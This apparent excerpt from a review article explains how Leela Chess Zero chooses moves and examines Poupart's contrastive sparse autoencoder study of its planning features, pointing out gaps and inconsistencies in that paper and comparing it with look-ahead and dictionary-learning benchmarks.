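# Contrastive sparse autoencoders and planning features in Leela Chess Zero

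## Leela Chess Zero, sparse autoencoders and two senses of planning

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only its rules. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, Leela beat its main rival, Stockfish, in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020.

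Nobody programmed chess strategy into Leela Chess Zero's network, so finding out how it chooses a move takes research. In June 2024, Poupart proposed a tool in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* that compares the network's internal state on positions from a good continuation with its state on positions from a worse one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) instead searched the network's internal state for moves that neither player had yet made. The two papers concern planning in different senses of the word.

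### How Leela chooses a move

Leela's network takes in a chess position and computes three outputs in a single pass. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. The win-draw-loss output gives the chances of each result for the side to move, and the third output estimates how many moves remain in the game. A move here means one turn by one player, so White's second turn is the third move of a line.

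Tree search then explores the future explicitly, using a tree whose root is the position on the board and whose branches are legal moves. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the engine repeatedly follows branches from the root until it reaches a position without an evaluation, which the network then evaluates. The engine carries the result back up to the root, adding one visit to every position on the path and updating each one's average value, Q. The simplest way to turn win-draw-loss probabilities into a value is to subtract the chance of losing from the chance of winning, so 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses give 0.3.

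At each fork the search takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant that sets how much the engine explores. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had nine visits, eight to move A and one to move B. The policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.3, and their average values are 0.10 and 0.05. Then A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.50, so the next visit goes to B even though A has the better average. When the search stops, the engine plays the most visited move. Leela can also add a term from the moves-left estimate to Q, which lets its developers tune it towards shorter games.

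The engine as a whole certainly plans, but it is much less obvious whether the network does so internally. Leela's training is one reason to wonder, because the policy learns to predict which moves the search will choose. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer* that generating the training games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and the policy has to approximate the result in one pass. It does this rather well. The engine has a mode that plays the policy's top move, and Jenner and colleagues cite a bot playing from the policy alone that reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs. That strength might come from pattern recognition, some internal computation about coming moves, or a mixture, and the moves alone can't show which.

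### Convolutional and transformer networks

"Leela" names a family of networks, and the studies in question did not use the same one.

Poupart studied a convolutional network, a type used by AlphaZero and first developed for images. Its layers compute an activation, a vector of numbers, for each of the 64 squares, and each convolution updates a square's vector using those of its neighbours. The network is residual, meaning that each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. An extra component rescales the numbers according to their averages over the whole board. The input consists of 112 eight-by-eight grids. Thirteen describe the current board, 91 describe the seven previous boards, and eight hold information such as castling rights.

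Under the neighbour-to-neighbour scheme, information about which piece stands on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner, a1, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains. This was one reason the project began switching in 2022 to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Leela's transformers treat each square as a token, as a language model treats a word or part of one. Attention lets every square draw information from every other square within one layer. The developers rated the policy of BT4, their largest transformer at the time, 270 points above that of their strongest convolutional network. Between two players, a gap of that size gives the stronger one an expected score of about 83%.

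Jenner and colleagues used an earlier transformer, T82, with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and 768 numbers per square. Its policy scores a move using only the final activations on the squares the piece leaves and lands on, so researchers have some idea where to look for information about moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) continue the work on T82.

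A second difference is the board history each network receives. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Leela's transformers, like Poupart's network, take the current position and the previous seven as input. Jenner and colleagues briefly retrained theirs to behave the same without the past boards, because their experiments needed slightly altered positions and it is hard to invent a plausible history for such positions. The retrained network was as strong as the original. Their results therefore concern a transformer that receives only the current board, while Poupart's concern a convolutional network that receives eight boards, so a finding in one network may not hold in the other.

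### From neurons to sparse features

Reading an activation one neuron at a time rarely works, because single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in both artificial and biological networks, and it also appears in chess networks. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three chess players looked at positions that activated a given unit of BT4 and rated how consistent they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Neurons averaged 2.05, while features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a layer's computation, averaged 4.15. The gap is wide, though there were only three raters.

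The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that sharing does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs, since overlapping features will seldom be active together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that this remains a hypothesis. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

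A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_e a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_d f + b_d, where each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises the average of

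‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature values, weighted by λ. This sum replaces a count of the active features, which would measure sparsity more directly but provides no useful gradient for training.

Suppose an activation is h = (3, 4) and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with λ = 0.4 and b_d = 0. Using the first two features at strengths 3 and 4 reconstructs h exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. If the encoder instead computes −1, −2 and 4.8, ReLU leaves f = (0, 0, 4.8), and the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 1.92, for a loss of 1.96, so training favours using one feature over two. It also favours a strength of 4.8 over 5, which would reconstruct h exactly but give a loss of 2.0. The penalty therefore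 makes sparse autoencoders somewhat underestimate feature strengths.

Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its strength halves its penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser. Many researchers prevent this by fixing every direction at length one. Poupart prevents it by multiplying each feature's strength by the length of its direction when computing the penalty. Poupart's dictionary has 2,048 features for activations of 256 numbers, and about 73 features are active at a time.

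The method needs no list of chess concepts in advance. It doesn't name the features it finds, so a person has to look at the boards and squares where a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's own units. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists this match among those that users of sparse autoencoders make.

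### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one specified piece of information from a network's activations, such as the square where a certain chess piece will land. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. The network may still not use the information to choose its move. A flexible enough probe can also compute the answer itself, which is why Jenner and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Leela with random weights as well.

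Ablation removes a feature or component, usually by setting it to zero, and then runs the rest of the forward pass. If the output gets worse, the network depended on that part in that position, but the result doesn't show what the part represented. Zero may also be unusual enough to disrupt later layers regardless of what the part represented, so a good experiment also ablates comparable parts elsewhere. If nothing changes, another part may have performed the same function. To ablate sparse features, Poupart first replaced h with the reconstruction ĥ and then removed features from ĥ one at a time.

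In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a slightly altered position, saves one activation, and inserts it into a pass on the original position. Jenner and colleagues measure the resulting change in the log odds of the best move, where a drop of 1 takes a probability of 50% down to 27%. A large drop shows that the patched activation carried information that differed between the two positions and mattered to the output. That information depends on the alteration, so adding a pawn that blocks a later check tests something quite different from removing the queen. Patching also mixes values from two passes, which may create a combination that the network never produces in normal use.

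These interventions can give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any one of several components can flip a decision even though removing any one of them leaves it unchanged.

### Two questions about planning

A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues helps distinguish the two senses of planning. White is to move and can win only by putting a knight on g6. Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

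To find what distinguishes the positions along this line from those along a worse one, a researcher plays the moves of each line, gives the network every resulting position and compares the activations. By the end of this line, the rook is on h4 in the input. A researcher may learn a lot about how the network evaluates the line from a feature that responds to the rook there, but the network need not have predicted any of the moves, because they have already been played in the positions it is given.

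Poupart's design addresses this question. The autoencoder receives activations from a root position, where two continuations begin, together with activations from a later position on one of them. An additional contrastive loss encourages it to separate what the continuations share from what distinguishes them. The root activations are identical for both continuations, so whatever distinguishes the two must come from the later positions, which the network has received as input. The seven earlier boards are also part of that input, and for a position three moves into a line they ordinarily include the root and the boards in between. The question still matters because the network does receive future positions during tree search, and how it tells them apart is part of how the engine plans.

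The other question, which the look-ahead studies address, is whether the network anticipates the line when its input is only the current board, with the rook still on d4 and the knight not yet moved. If activations on h4 carry information about the coming rook move, and the choice of the knight move depends on that information, the network is doing what Jenner and colleagues call learned look-ahead. A probe can test the first condition, but testing the second requires an intervention. Jenner and colleagues reserve "search" for something more demanding, the comparison of several lines inside the network, and did not test for it.

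Answering one question does not answer the other. Given the final positions, a program that only counted pieces could tell a line that wins a queen from a line that loses one without looking ahead. A network that does look ahead might still lack the kind of features Poupart sought, because it might represent a rook that is about to reach h4 quite differently from a rook that is already there.

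## How the contrastive autoencoder is trained on pairs of continuations

The idea of comparing a good continuation with a worse one comes from research on AlphaZero. Earlier studies had looked for concepts that a single position can show, such as a material advantage. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues also looked for "dynamic concepts", which appear only over a sequence of moves.

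AlphaZero's tree search supplied the comparison. From each starting position the researchers took the line that the search settled on and lines that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations along them. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ is the activation on the chosen line and z_t⁻ the activation on a rejected one. Many directions can pass this test, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

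Such a direction could still be an accident of the chosen positions, or something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if that version got better at finding AlphaZero's move in other positions of the same kind. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's own games could. Finally, four leading grandmasters tried puzzles built on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, though four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice.

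Each of those concepts needed its own optimisation. Poupart's contrastive sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features at once, from many pairs of lines. It also doesn't use the tree search that picked the better line, so "optimal" has a different meaning here.

### From championship games to pairs of lines

Poupart took about 20,000 games from the archives of the Top Chess Engine Championship and reports splitting them into 20 million positions. That would be 1,000 positions per game, several times the length of an ordinary engine game, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Positions had to come after the prescribed opening and after at least ten turns by each player. Poupart randomly drew 200,000 of the eligible positions for training and 20,000 for testing. The network then played out continuations from each of these root positions.

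A scoring rule chose the moves:

U = αV + βM + γP

V is the value of the position after the move, computed from the win-draw-loss output. M comes from the moves-left output and favours shorter games for the side that is ahead and longer ones for the side that is behind. P is the policy's probability for the move, and α, β and γ are weights. Unlike the formula in Leela's tree search, this one has no visit counts, so it can be computed from the network's raw outputs. The network evaluates only the current position and the positions one move later.

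The choice of weights can change which move is selected. Suppose move A leads to a value of 0.10 and has a policy probability of 0.6, while move B leads to a value of 0.25 and has a probability of 0.3. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.55, so A is selected. Lowering γ to 0.25 changes the selection to B, which then scores 0.325 against 0.25 for A.

To see which weights worked best, Poupart took eight versions of the rule that had survived a first random search and ran trial matches between each and a player that chose the policy's top move. He repeated the matches with four checkpoints of one ten-layer network, taken at different stages of training. Of the 32 scores, 30 were negative. (The paper labels them win rates, but the minus signs suggest wins minus losses per game.) Choosing by value alone averaged −0.55 across the checkpoints and scored −0.78 with the strongest.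 The best setting, used in the example above, weighted value and policy equally. It averaged −0.05, scoring +0.03 with each of the two weaker checkpoints and −0.13 and −0.15 with the two stronger ones.

The result makes sense because the policy learned to imitate a full tree search, while a value read off one move ahead involves no search. But it means an optimal trajectory is only a line that the network's scoring rule ranks first. Poupart does not report checking these lines against a stronger engine or a full search.

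For the suboptimal trajectories, Poupart removed the optimal move at each turn, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and sampled from them. This appears to apply to both players, so their mistakes can cancel out. In the first record of the released activation data, for example, White is to move at the root, and ten moves later the network gives White a 93% chance of winning on the optimal line and 96% on the suboptimal one. The labels therefore don't guarantee that the root player ends up better off on the optimal line, though a single record can't show how common such cases are.

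### Two positions in one input

Each input to the autoencoder joins the activations of a root and a later position end to end:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁺)]

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s_t⁻)]

Here s₀ is the root position, and s_t⁺ and s_t⁻ are the positions t moves later on the optimal and suboptimal lines, respectively. The autoencoder handles one square at a time. For e4, for example, it receives what the network computed for that square in the root position, followed by what the network computed for it in the later position.

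Poupart gives the activation dimension as 256 without explaining whether that covers one position or both. The activations in the released data have 128 numbers per square, and the released code joins two of these activations, so 256 is the size of the joined input for both positions.

The paper's diagrams show lines three moves long, but the lines in the released data run for 10 to 15 moves, and the pairs come from depths 10 to 15. At those depths, the seven earlier boards in the network's input no longer reach back to the root. They still show the last seven moves of the line, so the network receives much of the continuation as well as the position at its end.

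After that many moves, the two lines can share changes that the root doesn't contain, even though the method treats what they share as nearly the same as the root. In the record described above, Black has lost a knight and White a pawn by the tenth move on both lines.

Leela's input flips the board when Black is to move, so the root and a position an odd number of moves later have opposite orientations. The released code joins their activations without undoing the flip, which pairs e4 in one position with e5 in the other. Poupart notes that features can look different for White and Black, and suggests pairing only positions with the same player to move.

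### How the loss separates common from differentiating features

The feature vector has two parts, f = [c; d]. The c-features are meant to describe the shared starting position and the d-features what separates the continuations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no reason to sort its features this way, so Poupart adds a contrastive loss, the average over pairs of

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term adds up how much each c-feature differs between the two lines. In the second, ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, so a d-feature adds to the loss only if it is active on both lines. Take a small dictionary with one c-feature and two d-features:

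| Pair | c⁺ | c⁻ | d⁺ | d⁻ | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 |

Pair A has no penalty because the c-feature is equally strong on both lines and each d-feature is active on only one. In pair B, the c-feature changes by 0.5, and the first d-feature is active on both lines, which adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the penalty.

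Setting every d-feature to zero would also make the second term zero, and only the reconstruction error prevents this. Let the activations in pair A be h⁺ = (2, 3, 0) and h⁻ = (2, 0, 1), where the first number comes from the root, and let each feature stand for one of the three numbers. The features in the table then rebuild both activations exactly. With a sparsity weight of 0.1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.3, so the average loss is 0.4. If d is zero and c is the same on both lines, the decoder receives identical features and produces the same output for both. The output with the lowest average error is the midpoint, (2, 1.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 2.5 on each line. In general, the average error is at least a quarter of the squared distance between h⁺ and h⁻, so dropping the d-features adds the most error where the two lines differ most.

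The contrastive loss penalizes d-features only lightly when they are weakly active on both lines. In the trained model, an active feature has an average strength of about 0.36, and a d-feature active at that strength on both lines adds only 0.13 to the loss. The formula as printed also allows the loss to be reduced by rescaling features, a problem Poupart had fixed in the sparsity penalty. Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction halves a c-feature's share of the contrastive loss and cuts a d-feature's to a quarter.

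A further term is meant to make the c-features encode the root position. It trains the autoencoder to reconstruct h(s₀) from c⁺ alone and from c⁻ alone, again with a sparsity penalty. The c-features can also encode the lost knight in the earlier example, since it is the same on both lines and the contrastive loss favours putting it there.

More important for the claim about planning, the contrastive loss is symmetrical, so swapping the optimal and suboptimal lines doesn't change it. A d-feature that responds to a rook on an open file could therefore satisfy the loss perfectly even if it appeared on the better line in one pair and on the worse line in the next.

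Only a linear classifier uses the labels. It reads the d-features and outputs a probability 𝒫 that they came from an optimal line, with the loss

−log 𝒫(d⁺) − log(1 − 𝒫(d⁻))

If it gives 0.8 for the optimal line and 0.3 for the suboptimal one, the loss is about 0.58, compared with 1.39 if it gives 0.5 for both.

It isn't clear whether this loss was used to train the features or only to evaluate them afterwards. Poupart introduces the classifier to make sure that the d-features separate the two kinds of line, which suggests that it was part of the training. But the paper lists the classifier's results among the checks on the finished model, and Poupart's workshop poster describes training with only the ordinary and contrastive losses. If the poster is complete, the training pushed the d-features towards whatever differs between two lines, and did not directly target any connection with good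 play.

### The trained model and the gaps in its description

Poupart's trained autoencoder reaches an R² of 0.81 with about 73 of its 2,048 features active on a given input. Its reconstruction therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in the activations, and no feature in the dictionary captures whatever the network stores in the other 19%. Training runs with different sparsity weights showed the usual trade-off: better reconstruction required more active features.

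The training and validation sets give almost identical results, with squared errors of 21.7 and 21.8 and a contrastive loss of 10.7 on both, so the autoencoder did not just memorise its training inputs. The contrastive loss is well above zero, so the separation is incomplete. Poupart doesn't report how much of this loss comes from c-features that change and how much from d-features that overlap. The paper also doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, the sparsity weight, or the relative weights of the loss terms, each of which affects how strictly the two groups are separated.

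The paper's equations mark the optimal line with a plus and the suboptimal line with a minus. The caption of its opening diagram swaps the signs, almost certainly by mistake, since the rest of the paper follows the equations.

Two larger omissions are the layer the activations come from and the final weights for the scoring rule. The released files partly fill both gaps. In *activations*, lczero-planning's public collection of activation data, one subset of about 620,000 rows is named "lc0-10-4238.onnx-policy_lc0-10-4238.onnx_9". The first part of the name corresponds to the strongest of the four networks in the trial matches. The 9 at the end is consistent with the demonstration code, which reads layer 9 of the same network. If layers are counted from zero, as is usual in such code, layer 9 is the last of the ten.

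The word "policy" in the file name suggests that the moves came from the policy alone, with α and β set to zero. That would fit the trial matches, where the policy beat nearly every mixture, though a file name is weak evidence. If so, the optimal trajectory is the move the policy rates highest at every turn, for both players.

The number of root positions is a little uncertain too. A released set of trajectories has 100,000 training records and 10,000 test records, half the numbers in the paper. Each record holds one optimal and one suboptimal line, so the paper's figures may be counts of lines instead of positions. Six depths for each of 110,000 records would give at most 660,000 pairs, close to the 620,000 rows in the activation data.

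The model files are harder to match to the paper. Xmaster6y posted a 4.21-megabyte contrastive model in the "debug" folder of *saes*, the project's collection of trained autoencoders. Poupart's code is on GitHub under the same user name. The file's size fits the paper's description, since an autoencoder with 256 inputs and 2,048 features has 1,050,880 weights and offsets, or 4.20 megabytes at four bytes each. An ordinary autoencoder in the same folder takes up only 1.06 megabytes, enough for 1,024 features if it reads one position at a time.

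The demonstration loads the "debug" model, which is probably the one in the paper or a closely related one. Xmaster6y lists only one other folder, which has "policy" in its name, as the activation data does. The contrastive model in that folder is smaller, at 1,053,792 bytes, which is enough for about 512 features with the same input.

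## What inspection, statistics and ablation show about the features

Poupart first examined the features by eye, using maps of how active a feature was on every square of the boards where it peaked.

### Hand-picked features and unwanted ones

According to Poupart, one feature seems to concern protection. Poupart shows two of the 16 examples that activated it most. On one board, it is active on a king, on a square where kings traditionally find shelter, and along the path between them. On the other, Black's king is in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing the queen back might be a safe move. A second feature seems to concern threats by rooks. On one board, it marks a square from which a black rook could give check, and on another, a white rook can take a knight.

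These readings are plausible, though the protection feature needs a slightly different one for each board. Poupart describes the features and the boards as "cherry-picked". A few boards can't show how often the rook feature is active when no rook threatens anything, or how often it misses a real threat. Measuring this requires a written rule and a count over many positions, which Lin and colleagues later carried out for selected features of a different Leela network. To address the selection problem, Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 features in each layer of their dictionary. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample.

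The examples also make little use of the contrastive design. Each input joins a root position to a later one, but Poupart mostly interprets one board at a time, and suggests that comparing a feature's activity on the two boards might reveal more. Poupart also does not state whether the protection and rook features are c-features or d-features. The rook feature would be evidence about what makes a line good only if it were a d-feature that appeared more often on the better line.

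The appendix shows two features that Poupart considers unwanted. One is active mainly on a1, the lower left corner of the board, and sometimes on a8 when the network's input flips the board for Black. The other is active on almost every square of a position from one trajectory and on no square of an arbitrarily chosen board. Poupart compares features like the second to lookup tables, since they identify a particular line of play rather than something other lines could share. It isn't clear how many of the 2,048 features have either problem.

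### Activation rates and the optimality classifier

Poupart also computed statistics for the whole dictionary on test data, and trained a linear classifier to tell optimal from suboptimal lines.

| Measure | c-features | d-features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active less than 0.1% of the time | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Features active more than 10% of the time | 58 | 119 | 177 |
| Classifier precision | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
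| Classifier recall | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| Classifier F1 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.578 |

Poupart calls the rarest features dead and the most frequent ones overactive. The two groups contain 330 features, or 16% of the dictionary. The autoencoder handles one square at a time, so an overactive feature, which fires on more than 10% of inputs, is active on more than six squares of an average board and is less likely to have a specific meaning. On an average input, at least 17.7 of the roughly 73 active features, about a quarter, come from the 177 overactive ones.

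Rarity is less clearly a defect. A rate of 0.1% is one square in every 16 boards. A feature for en passant, a pawn capture that is seldom available, could be rarer than that and still be meaningful.

The c-features also concentrate on fewer trajectories than the d-features, and Poupart concludes that they have overfitted to some of them. Part of the difference may come from the design, since the c-features are meant to describe the root, which stays the same along a trajectory, while the d-features describe positions that change.

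The classifier's scores are weak. Precision is the share of inputs labelled optimal that are optimal, recall is the share of optimal inputs that are labelled optimal, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each optimal position has a suboptimal partner, so the two classes should be the same size. With 1,000 inputs in each class, the classifier that uses all the features would label 571 of the optimal inputs and about 407 of the suboptimal ones as optimal. Its accuracy would be 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 57% for the d-features alone and 54% for the c-features alone. Labelling every input optimal would give an F1 of 0.67, higher than any score in the table.

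The classifier appears to judge each square separately, so its score may understate how much the features reveal about which line is better. An empty corner may carry almost no information about this, and combining all 64 squares could give a much higher score. Poupart doesn't report a combined score, or one for a classifier trained on the original activations. Without the second score, it's hard to know whether the dictionary lost the relevant information or the layer never contained much of it.

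Poupart writes in the text that the classifier did better with c-features than with d-features, which contradicts the table. An error in the text seems more likely than swapped rows in the table, because the d-features are the ones meant to separate the lines. If the c-features were identical on both lines, as the contrastive loss encourages, a classifier reading only those features would give both members of a pair the same label and be right exactly half the time. The table's 54% accuracy for c-features suggests that they still encode some of the difference between the lines, though Poupart gives no error bars.

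Even a much higher score for the d-features wouldn't show that they represent plans, since a feature that only tracks material in the later position could help separate the lines. The activations also seem to come from the network's last layer, just before it estimates each side's chances, so they probably contain a general evaluation of the position.

The way Poupart generated the lines could also help the classifier. Both players avoid their preferred moves on a suboptimal line, and the network receives the last seven boards, so a d-feature might respond to strange play regardless of who benefits. One check would be to compare only lines that end with equal material and similar evaluations. If the classifier still worked on those, the simpler explanations would look less likely.

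### Clusters of positions and features

Poupart clustered the test samples twice, once using the c-features and once using the d-features. The two clusterings were only weakly correlated (around 0.1), which Poupart takes as a sign that the two sets of features represent different things. However, the two sets of clusters did not clearly differ in how specific they were to a square, a trajectory or a type of line.

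The paper's entropy figures for optimality and trajectories are probably swapped. Poupart measures specificity by entropy, which is zero when every sample in a cluster has the same label. For the optimal and suboptimal labels, the paper gives average entropies of 2.5 for the c-features and 2.9 for the d-features, but entropy with two labels can't exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats). The values given for trajectories, 0.57 and 0.62, would fit. If the figures are swapped, the d-features sort samples by optimality no better than the c-features do.

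Poupart also clustered the features themselves and arranged them in a tree, intended as an automatic taxonomy. Many features were outliers. The groups reflected when features were active, but features in the same group did not have especially similar dictionary directions. Poupart did not label the branches, so the tree doesn't yet help anyone understand what the features mean.

### Removing features on chess puzzles

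None of this evidence shows whether the network uses the features to choose a move. Poupart addressed that question in a later workshop poster, using Lichess puzzles and comparing the contrastive autoencoder with an ordinary one.

Poupart first recorded the network's perplexity on the puzzles. For a single move, perplexity is one divided by the probability that the network gives it, so a correct move with a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. Poupart then removed features one at a time from the reconstructed activations and measured how each removal changed both the perplexity and the quality of the autoencoder's reconstruction.

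Poupart reports that contrastive features had more effect on performance, which the poster calls "planning impact", while ordinary features had more effect on reconstruction. This is the most direct evidence that the contrastive features matter to the network's play. But the poster presents the result only as a captioned density plot, without average effects, the number of puzzles, error bars or a statistical test, so the size of the difference is unknown.

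The choice of baseline could also distort the comparison. The poster lists the network's original perplexity and its perplexity after each removal, but not its perplexity after reconstruction alone. Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 50%, reconstruction lowers this to 40%, and removing a feature lowers it to 38%. The perplexities are 2, 2.5 and 2.63. Measured from the original network, the feature seems to add 0.63 to the perplexity, but 0.5 of that comes from the reconstruction error. If Poupart used the original network as the baseline, an autoencoder that damaged play more would make all its features look more important.

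This kind of damage occurs in language models. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that replacing an activation with its full reconstruction hurt performance even before they removed any feature. They avoided the problem by subtracting the chosen features from the original activation.

The contrastive autoencoder needs a pair of positions, but a puzzle has only one, and Poupart's poster doesn't include an explanation of what filled the other half of the input. The sizes of the two dictionaries are also missing. In the released files, the ordinary autoencoder is a quarter the size of the contrastive one. If Poupart compared those two, each ordinary feature might have a larger effect on reconstruction just because there are fewer of them.

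Even a clear ablation result would need a control before it counted as evidence of planning. Removing a feature that detects the king's position could make the network fail a puzzle, even one that asks for checkmate in a single move. Running the same ablations on quiet positions would show whether the contrastive features matter especially for tactics or for choosing moves in general.

### The workshop reviews

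The poster was for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. Poupart published a summary of the reviewers' main criticisms, with a plan for answering them. The poster includes some of the planned work.

| Criticism | Planned reply | In the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail about training, including the layer | None listed | No layer or training settings |
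| No comparison with other methods | Compare with ordinary autoencoders, simple heuristics and other techniques | Comparison with an ordinary autoencoder, in the ablation only |
| A few cherry-picked features | Show more features | The rook feature again, with a link to an online demonstration |
| Clusters without labels or a clear use | Remove or rethink the clustering | No clustering |
| Weak scores and no demonstrated effect on play | Remove individual features and measure the effect | The ablation, without effect sizes |

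The reviewers were right about comparisons, since the paper directly compares the contrastive autoencoder with an ordinary one only on the angles between dictionary directions, which were similar in both. Poupart concedes on the poster that the interpretation of the features and the analysis of their relevance are both "shallow". The paper's public listing has only the original version, which Poupart submitted on 6 June 2024, so the ablation was never added to the paper.

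Poupart left one larger task for future research, a proper benchmark for features in chess networks. Another group was already working on something similar.

### Testing features against known board facts

Chess suits this kind of benchmark because a program can check many facts about a position exactly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses such checks to test sparse autoencoders on a small language model that had learned chess from 16 million game records. The records contained only moves, so the model had to infer where the pieces stood.

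The researchers wrote programs to check facts such as whether a knight stands on f3 or whether the player to move is in check. To measure coverage, they found the feature that best predicts each fact and averaged the F1 scores of those features. To measure board reconstruction, they selected features that were right at least 95% of the time about some fact in one set of 1,000 games, then used them to rebuild the boards in another 1,000.

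The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction for piece positions. Autoencoders trained on a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01, so most of the result came from what the model had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, which suggests that the autoencoders missed some of the information in the model.

The random copy was especially useful for the more strategic facts:

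| Fact | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The score of 0.96 for the player's queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 obtained with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some facts correlate with the move number. For example, a queen is more likely to be gone late in a game. Poupart's scores have no such baseline. One would be particularly important for Leela, because its input already contains the board and even a network with random weights would pass on some of that information.

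Karvonen and colleagues also compared dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features. The two did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction quality, but the larger one did better on the board tests. Poupart's R² of 0.81 and average of 73 active features are therefore little evidence of whether the features match chess concepts. Karvonen and colleagues also present a rook threat feature, found in the language model, as an example of a detector with a precision above 95%, but Poupart gives no precision for the rook feature in Leela.

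The tests compare features with a list of facts that researchers choose, so they would miss an unfamiliar concept that the network invented. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Because the facts concern single positions, testing d-features would need facts about change, such as whether a line wins a piece or opens a file for a rook.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) scores features of the chess network Maia-2 against 93 labelled concepts, because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether a dictionary captures chess structure. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses Karvonen and colleagues' tests to compare eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on a model of the board game Othello.

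### Replication and extension

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the contrastive autoencoder on Leela or applied it to another chess network. Much of the analysis of the trained features could be repeated with the files that Xmaster6y released. Retraining the autoencoder from the paper's description would be harder because settings are missing. Lin and colleagues cite Poupart's work among earlier approaches that they call "primarily static and local", and they use a different method.

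The closest thing to an extension is SCALPEL, a method Zehavi and colleagues introduced in 2026 to remove information about particular authors from language models. They cite Poupart as the inspiration for splitting the dictionary into a common block and a block specific to the information they want to remove. They suggest that a contrastive loss might help because ordinary training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing whatever varies most, which may not be what the researcher cares about. In one model, the three main directions of background activity had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target activations after the researchers removed the background.

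SCALPEL's contrastive loss uses the labels directly, unlike Poupart's. It pulls together different texts about the same author and pushes them away from background text. In tests on three families of language models, SCALPEL removed the targeted information more selectively than ordinary sparse autoencoders. These results support the general idea of dividing a dictionary by contrast, but they provide no evidence about the chess features.

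## Evidence of look-ahead from probes and interventions on single positions

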